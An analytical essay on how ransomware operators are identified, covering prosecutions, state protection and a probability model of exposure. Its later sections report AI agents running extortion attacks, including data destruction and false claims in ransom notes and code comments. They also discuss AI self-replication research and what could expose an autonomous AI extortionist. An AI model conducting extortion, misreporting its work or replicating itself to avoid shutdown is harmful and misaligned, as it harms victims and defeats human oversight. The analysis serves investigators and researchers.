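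American prosecutors accuse Volodymyr Tymoshchuk of attacking hundreds of companies with the LockerGoga and MegaCortex strains in 2019 and 2020, and then helping to run Nefilim, a group that rented out ransomware, until October 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges almost four years later, in September 2025, in *Ransomware Administrator Charged with Cybercrimes*. It said he had stayed ahead of the police for a time by switching to new strains when investigators learned to decrypt the old ones. Many of his alleged attacks still failed because officials warned the victims before he could encrypt anything.

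Tymoshchuk is Ukrainian, and the department's list of defendants places him in Kyiv, not in Russia. Ukraine helped with the case, and police there do arrest ransomware suspects. Ukraine extradited one of them, Karen Vardanyan, to the United States in 2025 after his arrest in Kyiv (Greig, 2026, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*). Yet Tymoshchuk was still free in late October 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*). The reward of up to $11 million covers information about his location, so the authorities may not know where he is. A person can apparently avoid arrest by hiding well, even without a government's protection.

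Two of his alleged colleagues were sentenced to prison. Artem Stryzhak, who rented Nefilim for 20% of his ransoms, lived in Barcelona. Spanish police arrested him in June 2024, and an American court sentenced him to 70 months. In the LockerGoga case, a court sentenced a Ukrainian programmer to 13 years (Antipov, *Украинский программист получил 13 лет тюрьмы. Суд поставил точку в деле LockerGoga*, September 2026). The court gave more weight to the source code on his computer than to his claim that the work was harmless.

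### Protection and priorities

These cases suggest a third explanation, that governments decide who gets caught. Some states protect certain operators, and others pursue only those they care about. Human error and contact with the outside world matter much less than either side of the argument assumes.

The best evidence comes from people who moved between countries. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who worked with a group linked to Conti, lived in Moscow. Police caught him in Georgia, and an American court sentenced him to 102 months in prison in May 2026, according to Apostol (2026) in *Conti, Akira Affiliate Sentenced to 102 Months in Prison*. His past slips and the records of his contacts were the same in both countries, but only Georgia was willing to hand him over. Maksim Silnikau, the Belarusian creator of the Ransom Cartel strain, seems to have come close to safety. He fled Spain but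 never made it home, according to Antipov (2026) in *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*, and was sentenced to 16 years in August 2026.

American courts can sentence only the people they can get hold of, so a list of American sentences would look the same however many operators Russia arrested. Such a list therefore can't show that operators get arrested only outside Russia.

Russia does arrest some cybercriminals, and Recorded Future thinks it sees a pattern in which ones. About a week after Western authorities acted against Cryptex in September 2024, Russian investigators opened their own case against it and a related payment service, and announced nearly 100 arrests. Arrests on that scale take more than a week to prepare, so the investigators had probably been watching for some time. In contrast, Recorded Future saw no Russian action against alleged leaders of Conti and the closely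 related Trickbot group in the months after European authorities put them on the EU's most-wanted list in May 2025.

Recorded Future attributes the difference to how useful each group is to the Russian state. Leaked chats show Conti members discussing their dealings with Russian intelligence officers, and in one a member supplied a list for military intelligence to review. A laundering service makes money but has little information to offer. On this view, Russia can give up the launderers when foreign pressure grows and keep the people who do it favours. Embarrassment at home also matters. Russian police arrested the head of the hosting company Aeza in April 2025, apparently because it had hosted a drug market that served Russians.

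Some of this evidence is weak. A criminal has good reason to tell his partners that he has friends in the security services, whether or not he does. The theory can also explain almost any outcome, since anyone Russia arrests can be called expendable and anyone it leaves alone can be called useful. To test it, someone would have to list the useful operators in advance and then see who is arrested. Recorded Future itself treats these events as indicators, not proof.

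The leaked chats also show that Russia is less safe for operators than the public record suggests. Recorded Future found references in the BlackBasta group's messages to detentions of Conti members that neither the Russian nor the English-language press had reported. One member told a colleague in September 2024 that he had just been released. When Russia arrested a man connected with REvil in November 2023, BlackBasta wiped the wallets and other data it had shared with him, which suggests that its members did not feel completely protected.

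Diplomacy also affects outcomes. Russia detained 14 suspected REvil members in the weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A Russian state news outlet reported that the detentions followed a conversation between the American and Russian presidents. Some of the men later received prison terms of several years, while a court released four others in June 2025 because they had already served their time. Even operators convicted in the United States may not serve their full sentences. Russia has recovered three convicted cybercriminals through prisoner exchanges since August 2024, although none was a ransomware operator.

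State protection mainly shields operators from arrest. It didn't stop the Justice Department from pursuing the wallet it attributed to Shchukin, prevent police from seizing LockBit's servers in countries that cooperated, or keep Matveev anonymous. Mistakes and outside contacts still largely explain how operators are identified and how they lose money and infrastructure.

Protection probably also affects how often operators make mistakes. Matveev could be talkative because being known put him at little risk, whereas an operator in Barcelona has more reason to keep quiet. Some of the carelessness among famous ransomware operators may therefore be a sensible response to low risk. If so, their cases make operators in general look more careless than they are.

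### What the public cases leave out

Almost everything known about operators' habits comes from those who were caught or named. Suppose that 80 of 100 arrested operators had reused an old nickname. This would suggest that reusing a nickname raises the risk of arrest only if fewer than 80% of the operators who are still free had done the same, and nobody has that figure. The contact explanation has the same problem, since free operators have used exchanges and rented servers too.

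Court documents add another bias because they needn't include the clue that started an investigation. Prosecutors can safely disclose a careless email address, since the defendant can't take it back and nobody else is affected. Disclosing an informant or secret access to a server could ruin other investigations. The FBI was inside REvil's servers before the group attacked Kaseya, an IT company whose systems served more than 1,500 organisations, in July 2021, but said nothing at the time to avoid revealing its access. If police generally protect their best sources in this way, published cases will overrepresent slips and underrepresent compromised servers and partners. The size of this bias is unknown, and it doesn't apply to every kind of contact, since prosecutors seem willing to describe exchange records.

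Identifying a ransomware group's brand is also much easier than identifying a person, because the group usually puts its name in the ransom note. Investigators distinguish absolute attribution, which means finding the attacker, from relative attribution, which only connects an attack with earlier ones. Van der Horst, Kho and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from firms that investigate ransomware for *High Stakes, Low Certainty*. These firms investigate partly because victims who want to pay must check that the recipient isn't under sanctions. The specialists relied on ransom notes and on technical traces such as internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. Attack methods helped less than textbooks suggest. The researchers compared 27 incident reports and found that different groups often used the same methods and that attacks by one group could differ considerably.

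If investigators struggle to tell which group carried out an attack, the group's name will rarely lead them to the attacker. Affiliates also move between groups. Stryzhak worked for both Nefilim and Hive, and Matveev allegedly worked for at least three groups. This complicates the count of 134 groups, which is a count of leak sites. A group counted as stopped may have lost its website while everyone involved found work elsewhere, and some of the 109 groups with no recorded action may have had members whom police arrested under another group's name.

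### An illustrative model of repeated contacts

A simple model can show how slips and contacts combine over an operator's career. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose each contact exposes the operator with probability r even if he handles it perfectly, because the exchange might be under surveillance, for example. Slips add a further probability s to each contact. If the contacts are independent, the chance of exposure over N contacts is 1 − (1 − r − s)ᴺ, by the formula used earlier for daily errors. If r is 0.002 (one in 500) and s is 0.01 (one in 100), slips are five times as likely as contact alone to expose him.

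| Operator | Contacts | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Makes slips | 200 | 91% |
| Makes no slips | 200 | 33% |
| Makes no slips | 2,000 | 98% |

Over a career of fixed length, the error explanation holds up well, because removing slips cuts the risk of being caught from 91% to 33%. But an operator who never slips only gains time, since he still reaches a 91% risk after about 1,200 contacts instead of 200. In general, avoiding slips lengthens a career by a factor of about 1 + s/r, which is six with these numbers.

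The answer therefore depends on the ratio of s to r, and r is especially hard to estimate. If r were 0.0002 instead of 0.002, even 2,000 faultless contacts would carry only a 33% risk, and if r were zero, an operator who made no mistakes would never be caught. The tracing study of database extortion could follow only two of 32 groups' money to exchanges that check identities, so r may be small for some payments.

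The 91% figure also looks too high beside the 19% of groups against which Meurs and his co-authors found any action. If every group had made 200 contacts, 19% would imply a combined risk of about 0.001 per contact, less than a tenth of the 0.012 assumed above. The two figures measure different things, because police may know an operator's name without ever acting on it, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the model as a forecast.

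The risk of arrest can be estimated by multiplying the risk of identification by the chance that police can and will reach the person. If that chance is 5% for someone in a safe haven, a 91% risk of identification becomes a risk of arrest of less than 5%. This is roughly the third explanation, and it fits easily into the formula.

The assumption that contacts are independent is a bigger problem, because many of them go through the same few suppliers. Suppose a faultless operator's 200 contacts are spread evenly over ten suppliers, and each supplier's records expose either all 20 of his contacts there or none. If each contact still has a risk of 0.002, his overall risk is only 2% instead of 33%, because he is taking ten independent risks rather than 200. However, the risk may be well above 0.002 for a supplier that serves many criminals.

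Independence fails in the opposite direction when records reveal more together than separately, as they did in Rey's case. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 records and almost two million among 2,000, so ten times as many contacts create about 100 times as many chances to match one record with another. Most pairs will be worthless, but the model includes none of them, so it may understate the danger of a long career. It also assumes that the risk ends with the last contact, but German police named UNKN almost seven years after GandCrab closed.

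Operators also differ in the risk they face. If half of them face a risk of 0.004 per contact and the other half face none, the average is still 0.002. But after 2,000 faultless contacts each, only about 50% will have been exposed, rather than the 98% expected if everyone faced the average risk. Nearly all of those still free will be from the safe half, which may explain why some careers are so long. ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026) notes that Silnikau had been on Russian-language crime forums since at least 2005. His long career could mean that contacts carry little risk, or that he was unusually safe until he went to a country where he could be arrested.

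Finally, r is unlikely to stay constant, since police pay more attention as the damage grows. If the risk starts near zero and rises steadily, reaching 0.002 at the 200th contact and continuing upward, the basic formula overstates the danger for small operators and understates it for large ones. An operator who makes no slips then has an 18% chance of exposure after 200 contacts, compared with 33% under a constant risk of 0.002, and a 99% chance after 1,000 contacts, compared with 86%.

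However, how much attention investigators give a gang depends on the harm it does, and the number of contacts it makes is only a rough guide to that harm. A gang that shuts down a fuel pipeline may become a national priority after one attack, while a gang that takes small sums from thousands of victims, like the largest group of database extortionists, may never become a priority at that level.

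## Do AI agents that run extortion make careless mistakes?

Every ransomware operator makes mistakes, but many people would expect an AI to make almost none, because software doesn't get tired or show off to its friends. In 2026 security companies recorded several extortion attacks in which AI agents did much of the work, so that expectation can be checked against what agents do. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command.

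Evidence on this question is limited. Sophos tagged 86 of the cases it handled between July 2025 and June 2026 for AI involvement, but on review confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34. The best-documented cases are those in which someone happened to be recording the machine or the attacker had left files exposed, so they can show what kinds of errors agents make but not how often they make them.

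### JADEPUFFER

In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) described what he considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from end to end. He directs threat research at Sysdig, the cloud security company that named the operator JADEPUFFER.

The agent entered through a known flaw in a server that Sysdig was monitoring. It searched the server for passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, then tested other machines on the internal network. Its real target was a separate production server running a database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to run. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal.

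The agent sent more than 600 payloads, short programs to run on the victims' machines. One of them created an administrator account on Nacos, but the agent's first login failed, probably because a faulty step had left the stored password blank. Twelve seconds later the agent tested two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and recreated it by a different method, and the next login worked. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the repair.

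The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Its program printed the random encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying. The agent had been reading the output of its earlier programs, so the key may survive in a transcript, but Clark treats it as lost.

The agent also wrote things that were apparently untrue. It wrote in the ransom note that it had encrypted customer data, but the payloads Sysdig captured show it encrypting only the configuration items and deleting whole databases. It also wrote in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that anything had been copied there.

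The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from bitcoin's developer documentation, and it appears widely in language models' training data. Clark gives two possible explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from that data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever arrives. Or the operator may have given the agent his own address, which happens to match the example. The address has 737 transactions and has received about 46 bitcoin, and somebody has moved every deposit out immediately. Clark can't tell which explanation is right because he never saw the agent's instructions.

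For the second reading to be right, the operator would have to be the person who controls the address in the documentation example, or someone who got access from him, because there are so many possible Bitcoin addresses that nobody would create this one by chance. It is also possible that a person copied the example into the agent's instructions as a placeholder and forgot to replace it, which would be an ordinary human mistake.

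Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objects that many reports of the case lost sight of the human who directed the model. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that this person looks like an amateur who let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone stored the keys, and who didn't provide his own bitcoin address. Walton's point about the address holds only if Clark's first reading, or something like it, is right. But Sysdig later conceded much of his objection, clarifying that a human had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied the credentials (McCann, 2026, *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*).

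According to that account, the operator was a person and the AI agent was his tool. Both helped lose the key, since the agent wrote the faulty program and the human apparently didn't check it. The case is therefore evidence about how agents behave under loose supervision, and only indirectly about how an AI would run its own operation.

The most striking faults also reduce the operator's income without exposing him. A gang that can't decrypt files gets a reputation for it and loses payments. An extortionist whose mistakes keep the money from reaching him can be hard to trace for that reason. If the victim had paid a stranger's address, the operator would have earned nothing, and investigators who followed the coins would have reached the stranger.

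### What changed when JADEPUFFER returned

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported on 20 July that the operator had returned to the same monitored server with ransomware built to destroy AI models and their training data. This gave Sysdig a chance to see whether anyone had corrected the errors.

The new program no longer had the fault with the key. It encrypted each key with a second, public key built into the program, so that only someone with the matching private key could decrypt it, which is how competent ransomware normally works. The new note contained no bitcoin address, and victims had to email for payment instructions, so the question about the address remains open. Clark does not say whether the human or the agent fixed the fault with the key.

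However, the agent made a new error. It failed to download the ransomware from the operator's server, apparently because it left out the dot at the start of the filename. It spent the next five and a half minutes writing and rewriting scripts to get around the problem. Clark presents this as a sign of skill, which it is, but adding the dot might have been enough.

The operator's worst security decision was to attack again. He returned to the machine that had recorded him and used the same contact email and source IP address that Sysdig had published after the first attack. Clark calls the email the strongest link between the two attacks. An operator has to keep the same contact address if earlier victims are to reach him, but this earlier victim had nothing to gain by writing. Perhaps neither the operator nor the agent had read the first report, or the operator didn't care because neither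 report names him.

### Aur0ra's open folder

Affiliates of Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora), a Russian-speaking group, used Cursor, a coding assistant that can also act as an agent. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Sophos's findings from Cursor records the company recovered in late August. The attackers gave agents stolen logins, a list of targets and a goal. The agents then mapped each network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input. They gained administrative control of some networks, and three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site. People still did the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

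The recovered instructions suggest that the humans were sometimes more careful than the agents. One operator told an agent to stop guessing the passwords of administrator accounts and to try "less noisy" methods, evidently because the guessing could set off alarms.

The agents weren't especially reliable either. Gambit Security, another security company, examined attacks on 10 of the group's victims in April and May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, most of the agent's commands failed to achieve their purpose on the first attempt. The agent revised them, and some eventually worked. In other cases, the attacker got only a report of what the agent had tried.

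The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) notes that Gambit and a third company, CloudSEK, both worked from infrastructure the group had left exposed. Markovic adds that both apparently used the same open directory. CloudSEK (2026) describes it as an Aur0ra affiliate's home folder, which anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held his files on more than 20 organisations, his command history from April to July, his chats with Cursor and the ransomware.

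As a precaution, this affiliate attacked victims only through rented relays, so his own machines never connected directly to their networks. But the open folder revealed more than a direct connection would have. A key inside the ransomware gave CloudSEK access to a finished negotiation, which led to the ransom payment address, where there were 7 bitcoin. CloudSEK and TRM Labs then found that payments from several victims had passed through the same laundering routes.

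Leaving the folder open was a serious human error. Some of the operators had also typed commands with the keyboard set to Cyrillic, which Sophos takes as a sign that they speak Russian. But coding assistants and computers normally keep records such as the chats and the command history, even when nobody makes a mistake. If the affiliate had closed the folder, anyone who seized or broke into the machine could still have found the chats.

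The same human mistake may therefore reveal more about an attacker who uses an agent. A folder like this one would always have shown what he stole, but the chats also show what he was planning and why. Northwave, a Dutch security company, found similar evidence in another ransomware case. The attacker had left behind scripts that looked machine-generated. They contained passwords and the names of the victim's computers, which helped investigators reconstruct the order of events.

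### Human and machine in the 3AM attack

In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into a group of British schools whose computer networks were linked. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 10 to 19 September, and that the attacker reached 50 machines and encrypted 37. Investigators from the security company Bitdefender had none of the attacker's own records, so they had to work out from the commands arriving at the schools' computers whether a person or a model had written them.

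In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu concludes, mainly from the timing of the commands, that a person was probably choosing each step while a model handled the retries. When a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would have needed longer to do a full rewrite by hand. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which fits a person deciding what to do next.

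Another clue was a command that tried to reach the schools' backup software with a port number and login method that didn't match the manufacturer's manual. Baciu considers this typical of a model that writes from memory instead of looking things up. People misremember port numbers too, so the error is weak evidence on its own. Baciu also acknowledges that Bitdefender couldn't tell which model the attacker used, or even whether a person was copying text between a chat window and the victims' network.

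These traces identify a working method, not a person. They show that an agent can have recognisable habits, as a human does, which investigators can use to connect attacks. They also suggest a division of work much like Aur0ra's, with a person setting goals and a model doing the repetitive part. Bitdefender expects more attacks of this kind in 2027, because they make economic sense. An operator who delegates in this way can still make mistakes, such as leaving a folder open.

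### How machine errors differ

JADEPUFFER's agent repaired a failed login in half a minute but never corrected its failure to save the encryption key. This is probably because the failed login produced a visible error, whereas encryption works even if the key isn't saved. Agents are good at fixing failures that are reported back to them, but a wrong bitcoin address doesn't produce an error message, and neither does a revealing entry in someone else's server log. Human operators have the same limitation, but it means that an agent's speed at correcting errors is weak evidence of its security.

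Inventing details is the fault people most often associate with language models. Someone who forgets a port number usually realizes it and looks the number up, whereas a model may produce a plausible number with no sign of doubt. If the number is wrong, the command fails and the agent tries again, but an invented payment address would go unnoticed until somebody paid. An agent could be just as wrong about which records a company keeps.

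AI agents can also narrate their work needlessly. The payloads in the first JADEPUFFER attack were full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were the most profitable to destroy. Clark points out that people rarely annotate commands they will use once, while models do so by default. These comments are the closest thing in these cases to Rey's chatter on Telegram, because the extortion didn't require them and investigators could read them. But Rey talked about his family, whereas a model's comments are mostly about the task, so they are more likely to reveal the plan than to identify the person behind it.

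False reports of success could do more harm to the operator's security. An operator who relies on an agent to use a relay or delete a file usually learns from the agent whether it did so. If the agent reports that data is "already backed up" when it isn't, its other reports are less reliable too. Some reports do hold up, however. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, checked agents' claims in a card-theft campaign against stolen data on the attacker's server and malicious code still running on shops' websites, and found substantial parts of the claims accurate. In the same campaign, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed a victim's data, so an agent can also do what it reports and still cause needless damage.

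Copies of one model may share a fault. Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance of making a certain revealing error. If they are people who err independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes it, and more than a handful are very unlikely to. If they are copies of one model and the error depends only on the model, there is a 99% chance that none makes it and a 1% chance that all do. The average number who make the error is one in both cases, but an investigator who finds a fault in one copy has reason to look for it in the others.

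No one seems to have measured whether AI agents that run extortion make careless mistakes. The nearest evidence is that the JADEPUFFER agent acted on text that someone had planted on the monitored machine, in sessions weeks apart. A person fooled once might have become suspicious, but an agent that starts each session afresh may not. However, Sela found that the agents in the card-theft campaign used mostly different methods against different victims, so one model does not always behave the same way.

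### Which human causes fall away

AI agents don't get tired as people do, but they may lose track of what they did earlier in a long task because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. One of the programs in the card-theft campaign addresses this by keeping a permanent memory and a searchable archive of past sessions. These make forgetting less likely, but they also create a record that others can copy, as Gambit did when it recovered the attacker's server.

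Using AI agents also removes boredom, which may matter most for the humans who remain. The administrators of booter services tended to quit because the work was dull. If agents take over the dull work, some operators may stay in business longer and so deal with more outsiders.

None of these cases shows an agent seeking fame. The person directing the agent may still want fame, and a model trained on human writing could imitate a boastful ransom note without wanting anything.

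Economic pressure applies to AI agents too, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. Van de Sandt found that criminals skip precautions that take time or drive away customers. Running an agent also costs money. According to the card thief's own records, each completed scan cost $25.46 on average, and checking every step twice would have raised that figure. An operator may well set up an agent to take shortcuts to save money. Ignorance also remains a cause of mistakes, since an agent that has never learned how a certain company keeps records can't take precautions against them.

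### Are these faults temporary?

These mistakes may be limited to one year's agents, and better models may stop losing keys. The second JADEPUFFER attack supports this, since that fault was gone within weeks. After the first attack, ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, judged that autonomous agents produced unreliable payloads that were likely to result in broken extortion demands. That judgement already looks dated about agents' technical ability, though a working ransom demand needs more than technical skill.

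Sela's account of the card thefts is the best 2026 evidence on long tasks. The agents ran for hours at a time, almost unattended, and the operator typed only a few short prompts per target. Between 10 and 15 September he launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, usually in less than a day each. Sela writes that the agents were more patient and persistent than most human attackers could be.

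This shows that agents can finish long intrusions, but not that they can keep an operator hidden, because Gambit reconstructed the campaign from a server containing the agents' logs and the operator's spending records. Stealing card numbers is also simpler than extortion in that the thief doesn't have to negotiate or give anything back.

Operators will probably use more reliable agents to run more attacks. Suppose an attack uses 600 payloads, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a revealing fault that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such fault in the attack is then 45%. Cutting that to 5% would require a rate of about one in 12,000. But an operator who then ran 105 attacks, as the card thief did in six days, would have a better than 99% chance of at least one fault. These rates are invented and the faults may not be independent, but the calculation shows why a large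 improvement in reliability need not make an operator safer if he also attacks more victims.

Still, nothing in these cases suggests there is a limit to how far the error rate can fall. Saving a key, checking an address and leaving out comments are easy for a system that has learned to do them. It would be unwise for police to rely on agents making the same mistakes they made in 2026.

### What a flawless AI is, and what it doesn't know

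It therefore makes sense to test the error explanation against its hardest case, a flawless AI. The term here means an AI operator that always follows its own security practice and never draws a bad conclusion from the information it has. It doesn't forget a precaution, skip one to save money, invent facts, or assume that a step worked without checking. This definition rules out slips and those of Reason's mistakes that better reasoning would have prevented, and no agent in these cases comes close to meeting it.

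Such an AI still can't know everything that other people record. It can read an exchange's privacy policy, but it can't see whether the exchange follows it. When it rents a server, it can't inspect the host's backups or find out whether police have copied them. It may estimate these risks very well, but a reasonable decision can still turn out badly without being a mistake.

The definition also applies only to the AI, so its partners, suppliers and victims may be careless or dishonest, or may be working with the police. The definition takes the aim of making money from extortion as given, although an AI that reasoned perfectly might decide that another activity paid better for less risk. In the model of repeated contacts, a flawless AI has an s of zero, but r, the risk of a contact it handles perfectly, can still be greater than zero.

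## What would expose an AI that made no mistakes but still had to transact?

The contact explanation predicts that even a flawless AI would sometimes be exposed, because r, the risk of a perfectly handled contact, is greater than zero. Written out in full, the argument for this has five premises:

1. The operator needs things that other people control.
2. Getting them leaves records that the operator can't delete.
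3. Investigators can reach those records.
4. Investigators can link the records to each other and to something they can act on.
5. Acting on the link does the operator real damage.

For one contact, r is roughly the chance that a record exists, that investigators reach it, that they link it to something, and that acting on the link works. If each of these had a one in five chance, r would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, close to the 0.002 in the earlier model. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument requires, since a contact is harmless if any of the four conditions fails. The human cases support all five premises at least some of the time, but part of that support comes from facts about people, such as that they travel and that police can lock them up.

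### What an AI needs from others

Human extortionists want money for housing, travel and luxury, and these wants create many of their contacts with the outside world. Investigators seized Antropenko's car, and police caught Zolotarjovs away from Moscow, where he lived. An AI doesn't need housing or travel, and it may never need ordinary money. If so, it could skip cashing out, the stage at which an exchange or a bank is most likely to ask for a name.

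But an AI can't even plan an attack unless a computer is running the model, and that computer usually belongs to someone else. A person can plan one in his head without leaving a record. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what the computing power costs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The largest model they ran themselves takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller models run on one older chip for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

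The invented manufacturer's ransom of 6 bitcoin would be worth $390,000 at about $65,000 per bitcoin, enough to run one of the smaller models for more than 20 years. The AI might therefore need to extort only once, but it would have to keep dealing with a hosting company to stay running, whereas a human could take the money and never speak to a supplier again. The most capable models need far more hardware, which raises the cost and leaves fewer suppliers to choose from.

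An AI built on a commercial model that its developer runs, such as GPT or Claude, is even more dependent. Unlike a human extortionist, who can think without a supplier, it needs the developer's computers to process every instruction and produce every answer. The company can therefore keep copies of both and close the account.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this kind of operator in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The UK AI Security Institute then built RepliBench (2025), which tests the skills such an agent would need: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there.

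Some of the tests involve relevant contacts, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves elsewhere and staying there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, cites an evaluation in which models had particular trouble with identity verification. Newer models may have improved at this, or the tests may differ. The institute warns that its tests are simplified and that passing them does not guarantee success in reality.

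Air and colleagues tested the later stages in 2026, but their agents took machines without paying for them. They asked each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied a freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. In another experiment, a small model given a single instruction copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and the agents knew where to look. The experiments show that an AI could do without a hosting company under favourable conditions, but they involved no payments, so they can't show how well it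 would manage as a customer.

### Would the records exist, and could police get them?

A hosting firm keeps the same records on every customer, but an AI has no identity of its own to put on the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that would earn enough to cover their own running costs, predicts that they will depend on services that accept cryptocurrency, because it is hard for anything other than a natural person to use a bank. That leaves the AI with fewer suppliers.

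The American rule that would apply most directly to these suppliers does not seem to have taken effect. The US Commerce Department proposed it in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run KYC checks on foreign customers and report foreign transactions that could result in the training of certain AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes it as still unfinished in 2026 and adds that customer checks have been part of the export licences for advanced AI chips since January. VOVE ID has a commercial interest in such rules.

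Even if the rule took effect, its reporting duty would apply to training, so an AI that rented one or two chips to run an existing model would probably face only the identity check.

Payment companies are developing a check for AI agents called "know your agent", which PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* describes as establishing which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits. A shopping agent can pass because a customer sent it, but an AI operator acting for itself would have to use somebody else's authority, and that person could later disown the payment. PYMNTS also points out that agents work around the clock and retry persistently, which looks like fraud to banks' detection systems. An AI might therefore attract attention without making any mistakes, though this behaviour will probably become a weaker signal of fraud as honest agents become common.

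The law is less developed than the technology. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised way to delegate payment authority to an AI agent that is not a legal person, and no settled way to divide responsibility when something goes wrong. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, similarly notes that existing financial laws assume a human decided to pay. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, concludes that nobody can yet reliably prevent one agent from cloning or impersonating another at scale.

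These gaps make it easier for an AI to get an account, but they don't remove the records it leaves. If it opened an account in a stranger's name, the stranger could complain, and the company would still have the payments and logs. The company could use them to find the account and close it, even though they wouldn't lead to a person.

Police would have about as much access to these records as they do when the operator is human, so the assumption that they can get them would often be wrong. A host in a country that ignores foreign police, for example, would protect an AI's records as well as a human's.

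### Can investigators link the records?

Address clustering works the same way whether a person or a program holds the keys, but written messages are different. Ransom notes, negotiation chats and emails to suppliers are samples of an operator's writing, and language models have made it much easier to identify who wrote a text.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

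A second experiment tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model extracted facts from the posts, a search program picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and two more models chose a match and rated their confidence in it. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compares attributes such as employer and city found 0.1%.

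Two tests on Reddit are closer to the case of an operator who changes names. In one, Lermen and colleagues split each user's comments into two sets, with a year's gap between them, and treated the sets as two people. The system matched about a third of the pairs at 99% accuracy. In the other, they tried to match users across film forums. At 90% accuracy, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This supports the earlier point that combined records reveal more than separate ones.

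The results probably overstate the danger to criminals. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and everyone in these tests had a matching account to find. When 90% of its matches were correct, the LinkedIn system found about 55% of the people and made about six wrong matches per 100 searches. If police searched for the owners of 1,000 criminal accounts and only 100 of those owners were in the comparison set, the same rates would produce about 55 correct names and 61 wrong ones. Such a match would be a lead to check, like the stray $7 that pointed to a second suspect in the IntelBroker case.

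The method would lose most of its evidence against a flawless AI, because it relies largely on what people reveal about their jobs, home towns and interests, and an AI has no such details to reveal. Its writing might show which model it is, but thousands of customers may be using the same one. Investigators could still link attacks by the AI's working habits, but that wouldn't show them where it runs.

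The method is much more dangerous to the people around an AI, including whoever launched it, than to the AI itself. Krebs used this sort of material to identify Rey, and an investigator may soon be able to attempt the same for a few dollars. If so, r is rising for human operators, and the older cases understate their current risk.

### What does it mean to catch an AI?

When police identify an AI that acts on its own, they may find an account, a server or a copy of a model rather than a person they can arrest. Identifying it is then useful only as a step towards taking away its money or infrastructure. An exchange can freeze the account, a host can switch off the server, or the owner of a machine can delete the copy.

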